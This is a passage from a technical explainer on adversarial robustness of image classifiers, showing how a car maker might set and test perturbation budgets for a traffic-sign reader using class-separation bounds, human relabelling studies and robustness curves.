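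The ℓ2 norm leaves even less room. The closest traffic signs are only 0.90 apart under that norm, and half of that distance is 0.45. This is below the CIFAR-10 benchmark's ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which a car maker might well borrow because traffic sign images and CIFAR-10 photographs have the same number of values.

When the perturbation budget is between D/2 and D, a model can still classify both unaltered pictures correctly, but it can't be robust on both, so a requirement for robust accuracy already can't be fully met. Once the budget reaches D, the full distance between the pictures, each picture lies within the budget of the other. A model that is robust on the first must then give the second the same label, so it misclassifies the second even when nobody has altered it, which lowers its clean accuracy.

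Below D/2 there is no such obstacle. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that for such data, some classifier has perfect accuracy and withstands perturbations of size r. This classifier picks the class whose nearest member is closest to the input.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. An unaltered example is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. If it moves by less than r, it stays less than r from its own class and more than 2r − r = r from all the others, so the answer doesn't change. Yang and colleagues include perturbations of exactly r in the theorem, but if two examples from different classes are exactly 2r apart, their midpoint is r from both classes, which causes a tie. It is safer to read the theorem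 as covering only perturbations smaller than r.

For a given collection of examples, the midpoint and the theorem together imply that perfect robust accuracy is possible when perturbations are smaller than D/2 and impossible when they can be D/2 or larger.

Yang and colleagues measured class separation in four image datasets under the ℓ∞ norm. Two of these were SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet photographs in nine classes.

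| Data set | Usual budget | Smallest distance in the training set | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.09 |

All four budgets are below the threshold, and SVHN's is the closest to it. The distances from test pictures to training pictures of another class were slightly larger, for example 0.220 for CIFAR-10.

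The theorem's classifier relies on every member of every class, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a neural network can match it. Yang and colleagues tested whether one can by including the test pictures in the training data, which would invalidate most other experiments. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 100% of the test pictures correctly, and 99.99% under attack at 0.031, so an ordinary network can represent a robust solution. The same kind of network fell far short of this when trained without the test pictures, because of how it was trained and not because of the distances between classes.

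### How far to trust the smallest distance

The smallest distance in a sample tends to fall as the sample grows, because each new example creates new pairs. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.27 among the 10,000 pictures that Risse and colleagues measured, and 0.212 among the 50,000 training pictures that Yang and colleagues used. Half that distance fell from about 34/255 to 27/255. In MNIST, the smallest distance was 0.88 among 10,000 digits and 0.737 among 60,000.

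This hardly matters for CIFAR-10, since the customary budget is well below either figure, but it could matter for the traffic signs. If their smallest distance shrank by the same proportion as CIFAR-10's, half of it would be about 7/255, and a budget of 8/255 would exceed the limit. This is only an extrapolation from another data set, but a car maker with millions of pictures should expect some pairs closer than any in the table.

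A single bad label can distort the measured minimum distance more than a larger sample can. The SVHN training set contains one picture twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5. The distance between the copies is zero, so taken literally, no budget above zero would be safe. The next closest pair is two 5s, one of them mislabelled as a 1. The table's figure of 0.094 holds only because Yang and colleagues removed these three pictures out of 73,257. In Restricted ImageNet, they removed three pictures that each appeared twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, along with two very noisy ones.

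Someone who wants a higher limit can use the cleaning step to delete the pictures that keep it low. A supplier should therefore list every picture it removed and give the reason. A wrong label is a good reason, and so is a picture nobody can read, provided the requirement also excludes such pictures. Pictures of two legible signs that happen to look alike should stay in.

A deeper weakness is that, for most CIFAR-10 pictures, the distance to the nearest picture with a different label reflects how densely the sample fills the space of possible pictures, and has little to do with what the pictures show. Yang and colleagues gave the training pictures random labels and measured the distances again. The average barely changed, from 0.479 with the real labels to 0.476 with the random ones. The smallest distance dropped from 0.212 to 0.125, which they take as a sign that the real classes are better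 separated than chance would make them.

Even an accurate minimum concerns only one pair. If two traffic signs out of 10,000 conflict at 9/255, the model must fail on one of them, and the best possible robust accuracy falls from 100% to 99.99%. The car maker's example requirement is 70%. To know whether a budget makes 70% impossible, the car maker has to know how many pictures the model must fail on.

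### The lowest possible robust error at each budget

One odd picture can conflict with a hundred others, so counting the pictures that have a conflict isn't enough. Suppose there are three pictures of a 30 sign (A, B and C) and three of an 80 sign (P, Q and R). A is 0.06 from P and 0.07 from Q, and B is 0.10 from Q. All other pairs with different labels are more than 0.20 apart.

At a budget of 0.04, an attacker can make two pictures identical if they are at most 0.08 apart. A conflicts with both P and Q, but a model can still be robust on all five pictures other than A, so the lowest possible robust error is one in six, or 17%.

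At a budget of 0.05, the attacker can close a gap of 0.10 between two pictures, so B conflicts with Q as well. The pairs A–P and B–Q have no picture in common, and the model must fail on at least one picture in each, so it must fail on at least two of the six. Failing on only A and Q is enough to resolve every conflict, so the lowest possible error is 33%.

In general, for two classes, the number of forced failures is the largest number of conflicting pairs that can be formed without using any picture twice. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derived this from the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Pair each picture of one class with a picture of the other. A pair costs 0 if its distance is at most twice the budget, and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest average cost that any pairing achieves,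 then

lowest possible robust error = (1 − C) / 2.

In the example at 0.05, the pairs A–P and B–Q each cost 0 and C–R costs 1. The average cost is 1/3, and the formula gives (1 − 1/3)/2 = 1/3, as before. This is the lowest error rate any model can achieve on these pictures. The formula assumes that both classes are equally common.

Bhagoji and colleagues suggest using the bound to decide whether a perturbation budget is large or small for a data set. They computed it for classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and compared it with networks they had trained to resist attacks. For the ℓ2 norm, they used 2,000 training images per class. The networks always did worse than the bound, and the gap grew with the budget. The gap was widest for CIFAR-10, where training failed beyond a budget of 1.5, even though the images are separated enough that an attacker would need a far larger budget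 to reduce the best possible model to guessing.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the bound gave almost no information. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it stayed at or near zero until the budget reached 0.5, then jumped to 50%. It jumped because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every picture the same mid-grey, and a model choosing between two equally common classes can then only guess. For CIFAR-10, the bound rose above zero once the budget passed 0.2, but the defences of the time had worked only up to 0.1.

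The 0.2 figure is higher than the 0.135 from Risse and colleagues' table because two classes contain fewer close pairs than ten. A car maker that compared only the 30 and 80 signs would likewise miss conflicts with the other 41 classes. Using a sample also tends to make the bound too optimistic. The best model for a sample can fit its peculiarities, so the lowest error on the sample is, on average, below the lowest error on all the pictures the reader will meet.

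Other researchers have since extended the bound to many classes. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) describes this work and adds to it. In this version, the model may answer with probabilities, so each picture has a probability of being classified correctly under the worst permitted perturbation. If an attacker can turn one picture from each of several classes into the same altered picture, these pictures' probabilities can add up to at most 1, because the model's probabilities for the altered picture add up to 1. The best possible robust accuracy is the highest average probability that respects all these limits.

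With 43 classes, the number of groups to check is enormous. García Trillos and García Trillos note that a tester can restrict the calculation to small groups of classes. The result is still a valid lower bound on the error, though it may not be the highest one.

Their own contribution is to bound the cross-entropy loss, which most training methods minimise instead of the number of errors. The loss is −log p when the model gives the correct class a probability of p. Suppose two pictures conflict. Giving the correct class a probability of 1 for one picture and 0 for the other produces one error on average, and so does giving it 0.5 for both. But the first option has an infinite cross-entropy loss, while the second has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, per picture. An engineer can therefore use the new bounds to see how far a training run is from the best achievable loss. A buyer whose requirement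 counts errors needs only the older bounds.

### Checking the limit against people

All of these calculations use the data set's labels to determine when the correct answer changes. But an attacker can produce a picture that isn't in the data set and that people would label differently from the original. If the data set contains no pictures like it, the calculated limit is too high.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this on MNIST. For each of 100 digits from the test set, they looked for the closest digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations to align the two. They then moved the original towards that digit as far as an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 or 0.4 permitted. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget, trying to make each look like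 another digit.

Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with an equal number of unaltered ones. An attempt counted as a success if at least 70% of people agreed on a label other than the original, so digits that had only become hard to read did not count. Everybody gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

| ℓ∞ budget | Label changed, automatic method | Label changed, edited by hand |
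|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Both budgets are below the 0.44 that the table of distances gives for MNIST, which implies that perfect robust accuracy is possible at 0.4. But people who looked at the hand-edited digits judged that nearly nine in ten had become a different digit. These percentages are probably too low, since a more patient editor might have succeeded with more of the digits.

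The limit from inter-class distances can be too high even if the sample is large and perfectly labelled. MNIST digits are all centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that even an infinitely large collection of them might not contain the altered digits.

The results also limit how high robust accuracy should be. Testers compare the model's answer with the original label, so if a perturbation makes people see a different digit, a model that agrees with them is marked wrong. At a budget of 0.3, a model that always gave the same answer as people could score no more than about 75 to 80% on these digits. At 0.4, it could score no more than roughly 12%. A model that scores higher is still giving the original label for some images in which people no longer see that digit.

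Other researchers had built such a model, with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% robust accuracy on MNIST at 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their 100 automatically altered digits for that budget, and it returned the original label for 96 of them. It agreed with the people's labels on only 63% of those digits and 12% of the hand-edited ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the wrong thing because it covers changes that make the original label incorrect.

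A model can be this insensitive to changes in a digit and still score well on ordinary digits if it relies on features that predict the label but don't define it. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels. In MNIST, this count is a fairly good sign that a digit is an 8, and it remains so under perturbations of up to 0.4. A model trained against large perturbations can come to rely on such features because an attacker can too easily change the more meaningful ones.

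An excessive budget can therefore make a model worse. Among the altered digits that people relabelled at 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist perturbations of 0.3 never did. The number of digits was small, but the pattern recurred in every robust model that Tramèr and colleagues tested. Even models trained against perturbations below 0.1 missed the new label more often than an undefended one. So the damage increases gradually, and staying under the limit doesn't avoid it entirely.

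The first version of the paper by Risse and colleagues called it "entirely reasonable" to expect robustness of 0.5 on MNIST. That was impossible, because a perturbation of 0.5 can turn every digit into the same grey square. With ten classes, no model could do better than one that always gives the same answer, which is right about one time in ten. The October 2020 revision lowered the figure to 0.3. This passes the test on the data because it is below half the smallest distance, but at that budget people in the experiment still relabelled between a fifth and a quarter of the digits.

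The evidence for photographs is thinner. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 pictures, and other work in which 32/255 was enough to blend one class into another. Half the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes is 27/255, so the two methods roughly agree, and the customary 8/255 is well below both. In ImageNet, a perturbation of 16/255 could make a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Some of the ImageNet defences that Dong and colleagues listed were designed for perturbations of that size.

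Two perturbations of the same size can have completely different effects on an input's meaning. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, at an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same ℓ2 size was invisible. No single budget handles both correctly, because a budget below 19 allows errors on the noise and one above 19 requires the model to call a pineapple a goldfinch.

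A better distance function would help, but a perfect one is unattainable. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance function that always agrees with people about which pictures belong together is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a function, one could classify any new picture perfectly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

### Using the limit in a requirement

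The car maker can combine these checks. It should start with a budget of half the smallest inter-class distance, measured on as many legible pictures as it has from the conditions in which the reader will work. Up to that budget, the data don't rule out a perfectly robust reader. If the car maker needs a larger budget, it should compute the lowest possible robust error and keep the budget small enough that this error doesn't exceed the failure rate it tolerates. It should then show people a sample of pictures altered within the budget to look like other signs. If people relabel a larger share of the pictures than the tolerated failure rate, the budget is too large.

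This test requires somebody to try to change the sign's meaning, whereas the human-tolerated range for frost or blur came from people judging pictures with randomly chosen changes. A careless attempt will make almost any budget look safe, as the difference between 37% and 88% at a budget of 0.4 shows.

If the sign reader must be almost perfectly robust, the figures available so far suggest that 4/255 is a modest requirement and 8/255 a doubtful one. If a robust accuracy of 70% is enough, one close pair at 9/255 doesn't prevent it, and the limit may be much higher. Nobody seems to have published the bound for all 43 classes or asked people to relabel altered traffic signs, so the car maker would have to do both.

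The distances between classes also help compare robustness requirements across data sets. A budget of 4/255 for the traffic signs is about 45% of half the smallest distance, while 8/255 for CIFAR-10 is about 23%. So 4/255 is the stricter requirement relative to how close the classes are. The comparison is rough because it rests on one pair of pictures in each data set.

But it would be a mistake to treat this limit as a requirement, for example by demanding robustness at 27/255 because that is half the smallest distance in CIFAR-10. The car maker can't learn from the distances whether anyone will attack, whether the attacker can make changes of that kind, or whether training can produce such a model. At 8/255, the distances in CIFAR-10 would permit a robust accuracy of 100%, but Croce and colleagues' leading model fell far short of that.

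The same reasoning applies to the stickers in the car maker's threat model, with the altered area in place of the ℓ∞ norm. In a further test by Tramèr and colleagues, the attacker could change a few pixels by any amount. People relabelled 55 of 100 digits, and in half of these cases 25 or fewer of the 784 pixels had changed, about 3% of the picture. The threat model allows stickers on up to a fifth of a sign's face. That is enough area to turn a 30 into an 80, and no reader should be expected to see the original number. The requirement is still reasonable because it has a second condition, that passing drivers still read the sign correctly. The car maker has to test that condition on people, because the area limit doesn't guarantee it.

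## Measuring a robustness curve and reading it

The car maker can use the distances between classes to work out what a perfect sign reader could withstand, but it has to attack its own reader to find out what that reader withstands. A single test at 4/255 measures robust error only at that budget, and the error might rise sharply at 5/255 or stay low until 12/255. A robustness curve plots robust error against the budget, so it shows where the error rises.

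Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, defined the curve for a classifier f and a distance function d as

R(ε) = P(there is an x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y),

where x is a randomly drawn input, y is its correct label and x′ is an altered copy. At a budget of zero the only copy is x itself, so the curve starts at the model's error on unaltered inputs. It can never fall, because a larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does.

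The idea of a robustness curve is older than the name. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in a journal in 2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli argued that designers should simulate attacks on a classifier before deploying it, and gave examples from spam filtering, biometric identification and network intrusion detection. Biggio and Roli built on that work in *Wild Patterns* (2017) and plotted accuracy against attack strength, which they called a security evaluation curve. They illustrated it with two hypothetical classifiers. The one with better clean accuracy falls behind as the attack gets stronger, so a buyer who looked only at clean accuracy would choose the wrong one. Many researchers still plot accuracy, so their curves fall as the attack budget grows, while Göpfert and colleagues plot error, so theirs rise.

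### A curve from ten test pictures

Suppose the car maker somehow knows how far each of ten test pictures is from the reader's decision boundary, the border in the space of possible pictures at which the reader's answer changes. The distances are ℓ∞ distances in units of 1/255:

| Picture | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | 5 | 7 | 14 | 3 | 9 | 1.5 | 20 | 6 | 3 | 11 |
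| Correct when unaltered | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The reader already gets picture B wrong, so an attacker needs no perturbation at all, and B counts as zero. Sorted, the distances are 0, 1.5, 3, 3, 5, 6, 9, 11, 14 and 20. The robust error at any budget is the share of these numbers that are no larger than the budget:

| Budget | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 |
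|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 90% | 100% |

With ten pictures, the curve rises in steps. It goes up ten percentage points at each distance where one picture fails, and twenty at 3/255, where two fail. The steps become too small to see when there are thousands of pictures.

The car maker can read the curve in two directions. At a budget of 4/255, the robust error is 40%, so the reader falls short of the 70% robust accuracy in the example requirement. In the other direction, the requirement allows 30% error, and the reader stays within that limit at every budget below 3/255. This second use of the curve shows how far the reader is from passing, which a single failed test at 4/255 would not.

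Göpfert and colleagues also defined a margin curve, which counts changed answers instead of wrong ones. Picture B counts only from 7/255 on this curve, so the curve starts at 0% and is at 30% at a budget of 4/255. The margin curve needs no labels, so the car maker could compute it for pictures its cars collect on the road. But it counts a wrong answer that nothing can change as a success, so a requirement about correct readings must be based on the robustness curve.

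### Finding the distances

Computing these distances exactly is rarely practical. Risse and colleagues needed two days and 22 hours to do it for 100 MNIST digits and a network with a single hidden layer. They tried the same for the somewhat more complicated network in their other experiments, but gave up after 14 days because the program had not finished a single digit.

Testers therefore search for the distances with attacks:

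1. Record a distance of zero for every input that the model gets wrong unaltered.
2. Run several strong attacks on each of the other inputs, and note the smallest perturbation with which each attack caused an error.
3. Keep the smallest of these for each input.
4. Sort the distances and count, as with the ten pictures.

Some attacks search directly for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Scionis and colleagues describe one that starts from a rough estimate of the distance to the decision boundary and follows the gradient within that radius. Whenever the attack succeeds, it shrinks the radius towards the smallest perturbation that has worked so far. Otherwise, it expands the radius.

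Other attacks only try to cause an error within a fixed budget. Dong and colleagues use these to measure distance by running a binary search over the budget. If an attack succeeds at 8/255, fails at 4/255, succeeds at 6/255 and fails at 5/255, the tester records 6/255, the smallest budget at which it worked.

Using several attacks matters because each one misses some pictures that another can break. Suppose one attack needs a perturbation of 5/255 to break the first picture and 9/255 to break the second, while another needs 7/255 and 6/255. At a budget of 6/255, each attack alone breaks one picture, but together they break both.

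Attacks can miss perturbations that work, so a distance found this way may be too large but can't be too small. The measured curve therefore lies on or below the true one.

Certification errs in the other direction, because the true distance may be larger than the radius it guarantees. Counting an input as a failure once the budget exceeds its certified radius therefore gives a failure curve on or above the true one. If a picture has a certified radius of 2/255 and an attack breaks it at 5/255, it is safe at 1/255, vulnerable at 6/255, and undetermined at 4/255. The vertical gap between the certification and attack curves at 4/255 is the share of pictures that are undetermined at that budget.

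The gap between a robustness curve measured with attacks and the true curve is hard to establish. When Risse and colleagues calculated the true curve exactly, the measured curve followed it fairly closely, especially for small perturbations. This is encouraging, but the calculation covered only one small network, one attack and 100 digits.

Biggio and Roli object to the focus on the smallest perturbations, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the decision boundary and will want the model to be confidently wrong. This makes no difference to the curve for an attacker who knows the model completely, since a picture counts as lost if any permitted perturbation fools the model. It does matter for attackers who develop their perturbations on a substitute model. A perturbation that barely fools the substitute may well fail on the real model, so a test of such attackers should let them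 use the whole perturbation budget.

### Judging the attacks

A measured curve is only as good as the attacks used to produce it, and attacks vary widely in quality. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers, some defended and some not. Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries per image. A query is one pass through the network, either forward to get an answer or backward to get a gradient. The study kept the best perturbation each attack found, whereas many programs return the last one.

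They scored each attack by comparing its curve with a combined curve, which uses the smallest distance that any of the attacks found for each picture. Suppose a model's clean accuracy is 90%, and the combined attacks reduce it to zero at a budget of 10/255. An attack that never succeeded would leave an area of 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the accuracy curve up to that budget. If the combined attacks leave an area of 4 and the attack being scored leaves 5, it scores (9 − 5)/(9 − 4) = 80%.

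On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm, the best attack scored 97.6% and the worst 32%. The single-step method that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon scored 62.9%. No attack reached 100% under any norm, which is the practical reason for combining several.

Different implementations of the same attack can give very different results. APGD, a gradient attack that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% under the ℓ1 norm in its inventors' code but about 26% in ART, a widely used library. ART restarted the attack five times by default instead of once, so the attack ran out of queries before it had tried small perturbations. The inventors' code can also score lower than other versions. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, it scored 39.1%, while another library's version, which by default maximised a different measure of error, scored 97%. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 summary of this work by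 Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, advises practitioners to audit an implementation before relying on it. A requirement that names an attack should also specify the implementation, its version and its settings.

A tester can often tell from the results that an attack was too weak. An attacker with no limit on the perturbation can replace the whole picture, so a success rate below 100% shows a fault in the attack rather than robustness in the model. In AttackBench, one implementation of a boundary-following attack, run under the ℓ∞ norm with no such limit, succeeded on only 42.9% of CIFAR-10 pictures.

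A similar check works for the ℓ∞ norm at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every picture the same grey. The model can give that grey picture only one label, so if the most common sign makes up 8% of the test pictures, the robust error must be at least 92%. A lower measured value means that the attack missed perturbations that exist.

Another warning sign is an error that keeps rising as the attack runs longer. To check for this, Dong and colleagues recommend a second curve, with the number of steps or queries on the horizontal axis instead of the budget. Once the curve is flat, running the same attack for longer is unlikely to raise the error further, although a different attack still might.

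Results from a short attack can be badly misleading. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) compares attacks of 10 and 200 steps on 42 encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The share of inputs that survived the short attack had almost no correlation with how much robustness was lost under the long one (a rank correlation of −0.006). A measure of how far the short attack had shifted the encoder towards a wrong answer predicted the loss much better, with a correlation of 0.811. So a tester who can run only ten steps should look at how close the surviving inputs came to failing, and shouldn't use the survival rate to choose between models.

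An attack that is strong in general can also be poorly suited to the model being tested. Biggio and Roli describe a detector for malicious PDF files whose developers attacked it themselves in 2013. The developers' most aggressive strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suspected that the classifier's nonlinear form protected it. But that strategy suited linear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues then evaded nonlinear classifiers with a gradient-based attack, and the detector's developers later used the same attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

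The newest tools produce the whole curve at once. AutoAttack tests a single budget and returns no distances, so it has to be run again for every budget on the curve. Scionis and colleagues used 17 defended models to select combinations of minimum-norm attacks, then tested those combinations on 13 other models. With 12,000 queries per image, the combinations came at least as close to the best known curve as AutoAttack did for all 13 models under the ℓ1 norm, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞.

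The improvement under the ℓ∞ norm is small. AutoAttack already scored between 98.3% and 99.7% on the 13 models tested under that norm, and part of the shortfall may come from Scionis and colleagues reconstructing its curve with straight lines between about ten budgets. For the car maker's ℓ∞ clause, AutoAttack at several budgets is therefore adequate, and the newer combinations mainly save effort. Under the ℓ2 norm, AutoAttack's scores went as low as 93.7%. All these scores are relative to the attacks compared, so even 100% only means that no attack in the pool did better.

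### Sampling error

The choice of test pictures adds an uncertainty of its own. If the measured robust error is e on n randomly chosen inputs, the 95% margin is about

±1.96 · √(e(1 − e)/n).

| Measured robust error | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±1.9 points | ±0.6 points |
| 50% | ±3.1 points | ±1.0 point |
| 92% | ±1.7 points | ±0.5 points |

Researchers often test on fewer pictures when attacks are slow. Dong and colleagues attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures but only 1,000 from ImageNet, and Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 from each. With 2,000 pictures, as in the car maker's example requirement, a measured robust accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of ±2 points.

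Two models tested on the same pictures are easier to compare than these margins suggest, because the pictures that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose only one model is right on 60 of 1,000 pictures, the first on 35 of them and the second on 25. The first model leads by one percentage point, but the margin on that difference is about 1.96 · √60 / 1,000, or ±1.5 points, so the lead may be due to chance.

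A perfect score doesn't rule out rare but dangerous errors. If no attack makes the reader mistake a 30 for an 80 in any of 2,000 pictures, the true rate of that error could still be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence. None of these margins accounts for weak or faulty attacks, which can miss errors no matter how many pictures are tested.

### Curves that cross

The main reason to measure a whole curve is that the better model at one budget may be the worse one at another. Risse and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10 with two ways of training a network. One is adversarial training. The other, KW, after its inventors Wong and Kolter, minimises a provable upper bound on the network's error under attack. The robust errors under the ℓ∞ norm were:

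| Budget | Adversarial training | KW |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4/255 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 8/255 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

A researcher who tested only at 1/255 would recommend adversarial training, and one who tested at 4/255 or 8/255 would recommend KW. If the errors rise linearly between 1/255 and 4/255, the curves cross at about 2/255.

Sampling error can't explain the reversal if the figures come from the full test set of 10,000 pictures, which Risse and colleagues generally used. Weak attacks could in principle explain it, since every figure is a lower bound on the error. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network is wrong on at least 92% of the pictures, so KW loses its lead only if a better attack fools it on at least another 19% of them, which seems unlikely. The evidence is weaker at 1/255, where fooling the adversarially trained network on another 5% of the pictures would be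 enough to erase its lead.

The table also shows why a ranking isn't enough. KW ranks first at 8/255, but its robust accuracy of 27% is too low for any car maker to use. At the same budget, the adversarially trained network does worse than a program that labels every picture a cat, which has a robust error of 90% at every budget.

Curves can cross as often as one likes. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that the first classifier has the lower robust error at every budget on one list, and the second at every budget on the other. Three test points are enough to see why. Place them on a line, very far apart, so that each classifier's boundary near one point has no effect on the others. Then any combination of distances is possible, for example 1.5, 1.5 and 4 for the first classifier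 and 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5 for the second:

| Budget | First classifier fails on | Second classifier fails on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The first classifier is better at 1, worse at 2 and better again at 3. With more points, the lead can change more often.

The theorem establishes only that such classifiers exist, so how often real models behave like this has to be measured. Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of defences could change with the budget or with the number of attack steps. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet, each of ten defended models moved by at least two places in the ranking. But they saw only one pair of ℓ∞ curves cross at a budget larger than the benchmark's usual one, so most of these changes in rank must happen at smaller budgets. Under the ℓ2 norm, one of the CIFAR-10 crossings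 beyond the usual budget was between a model trained against three norms at once and a model trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations. Crossings seem most likely to matter when a buyer compares models trained in different ways, as in the table for KW.

A defence can also help at small budgets and do nothing at larger ones, so a test at one small budget can make it look sound. Biggio and Roli report on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that had to recognise 28 objects such as cups and detergent bottles. One version rejected any picture whose internal representation was too far from those of the training pictures. This helped against small perturbations but caused some extra errors on unaltered pictures. Under larger perturbations, the altered picture's representation looked just like that of the object the attacker had chosen, so the system did not reject it.

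Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by the area under the whole accuracy curve, which avoids having to choose a budget. They divide each model's area by that of a hypothetical model that withstands, on each image, the largest perturbation any real model withstood on that image. This score is convenient for a leaderboard but awkward for a buyer, because a model can score highly due to its accuracy at budgets no attacker will use. An average over budgets is informative for a deployment only if it weights each budget by the expected frequency of attacks of that size.

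If the car maker is sure of its budget, it can compare readers at 4/255 and ignore the rest of the curve. If it thinks any budget from 2/255 to 6/255 is defensible, it should check whether the candidates' curves cross in that range. If they don't, the exact budget doesn't affect the choice of reader.

### The bend near the training budget

Robust training usually targets a single budget, which often affects the shape of the curve. Risse and colleagues examined MNIST networks from three training methods, each targeting an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. All three ℓ∞ curves rose slowly at first, then noticeably faster after a bend between 0.1 and 0.2.

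A likely reason is that this kind of training rewards moving the decision boundary 0.1 away from each example, but no further. Many examples then end up just over 0.1 from the boundary and fail soon after the budget passes 0.1. The bend came at a larger budget for a method that also penalises closeness to the boundary, although its target was also 0.1.

A supplier who trains and tests at the same budget shows the model at its best. One sign reader trained for 4/255 might have a robust accuracy of 70% at that budget and 40% at 6/255, while another might have 70% and 65%. Both would pass a test at 4/255, but the second is much safer if the car maker has slightly underestimated the attacker. The car maker can ask for the curve up to twice the required budget, which takes the supplier little extra work to measure.

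The evidence is somewhat mixed on how much protection remains past the training budget. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) concludes that robustness doesn't transfer from one budget to another and calls this well established. But it also reports that a model trained at 0.2 kept substantial robustness at larger budgets, and in the MNIST experiments every robust training method did better than ordinary training even beyond its target budget. Protection evidently declines past the training budget but doesn't vanish at once, and the rate of decline has to be measured.

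A network with poor robustness can also have a curve with no bend. Risse and colleagues saw no bend in the curves of two networks trained at much smaller budgets, 2/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for German Traffic Signs. Those networks were far less robust than the MNIST ones, and their errors rose from the start.

### Converting between norms

The bend appeared only when Risse and colleagues measured perturbations with the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 curves of the same networks had none, so a curve in one norm doesn't simply stretch into a curve in another. Some limits do hold for every model, though. For any perturbation v of an input with m values,

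‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁ ≤ √m · ‖v‖₂ ≤ m · ‖v‖∞.

At the same numerical budget, every perturbation that the ℓ1 norm permits is therefore also within the ℓ2 budget, and every perturbation within the ℓ2 budget is within the ℓ∞ budget. An attacker with more options does at least as much damage, which gives

R₁(ε) ≤ R₂(ε) ≤ R∞(ε) ≤ R₂(√m · ε) ≤ R₁(m · ε).

So the ℓ∞ error at a given budget is never below the ℓ1 error. Inequality (4) in the first version of the paper by Risse and colleagues mistakenly puts the ℓ1 curve above the ℓ∞ curve. Göpfert and colleagues had the correct order a year earlier.

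The limits are far apart for images. Changing each of the sign reader's 3,072 input values by 8/255, or about 0.0314, gives an ℓ2 length of √3,072 × 0.0314 = 1.74. Robustness under the ℓ2 norm therefore guarantees that a model withstands 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm only if it extends to every perturbation up to 1.74. A model that withstands 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm is guaranteed to withstand ℓ2 perturbations only up to 0.0314.

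Robustness under the ℓ∞ norm implies robustness under the other norms at the same numerical budget, so Göpfert and colleagues conclude that showing ℓ∞ robustness is enough. The implication is of little use, because to cover the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a model would need ℓ∞ robustness at 0.5, where an attacker can turn every picture grey.

For linear classifiers the conversion is exact. Take one that adds up 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b and decides by the sign of the total, and suppose that the total for some input is 1.4. The attacker has to bring it down to zero:

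| Norm | Cheapest change | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Lower both values by 0.2 | 1.4 / (3 + 4) = 0.20 |
| ℓ2 | Lower x₁ by 0.168 and x₂ by 0.224 | 1.4 / √(3² + 4²) = 0.28 |
| ℓ1 | Lower only x₂, by 0.35 | 1.4 / 4 = 0.35 |

Under the ℓ∞ norm the attacker can change every input value at once, so all the weights count. Under the ℓ1 norm the most effective attack puts the whole change on the value with the largest weight. The divisors 7, 5 and 4 are the same for every input, so the three curves differ only in scale: R∞(ε) = R₂(1.4ε) = R₁(1.75ε).

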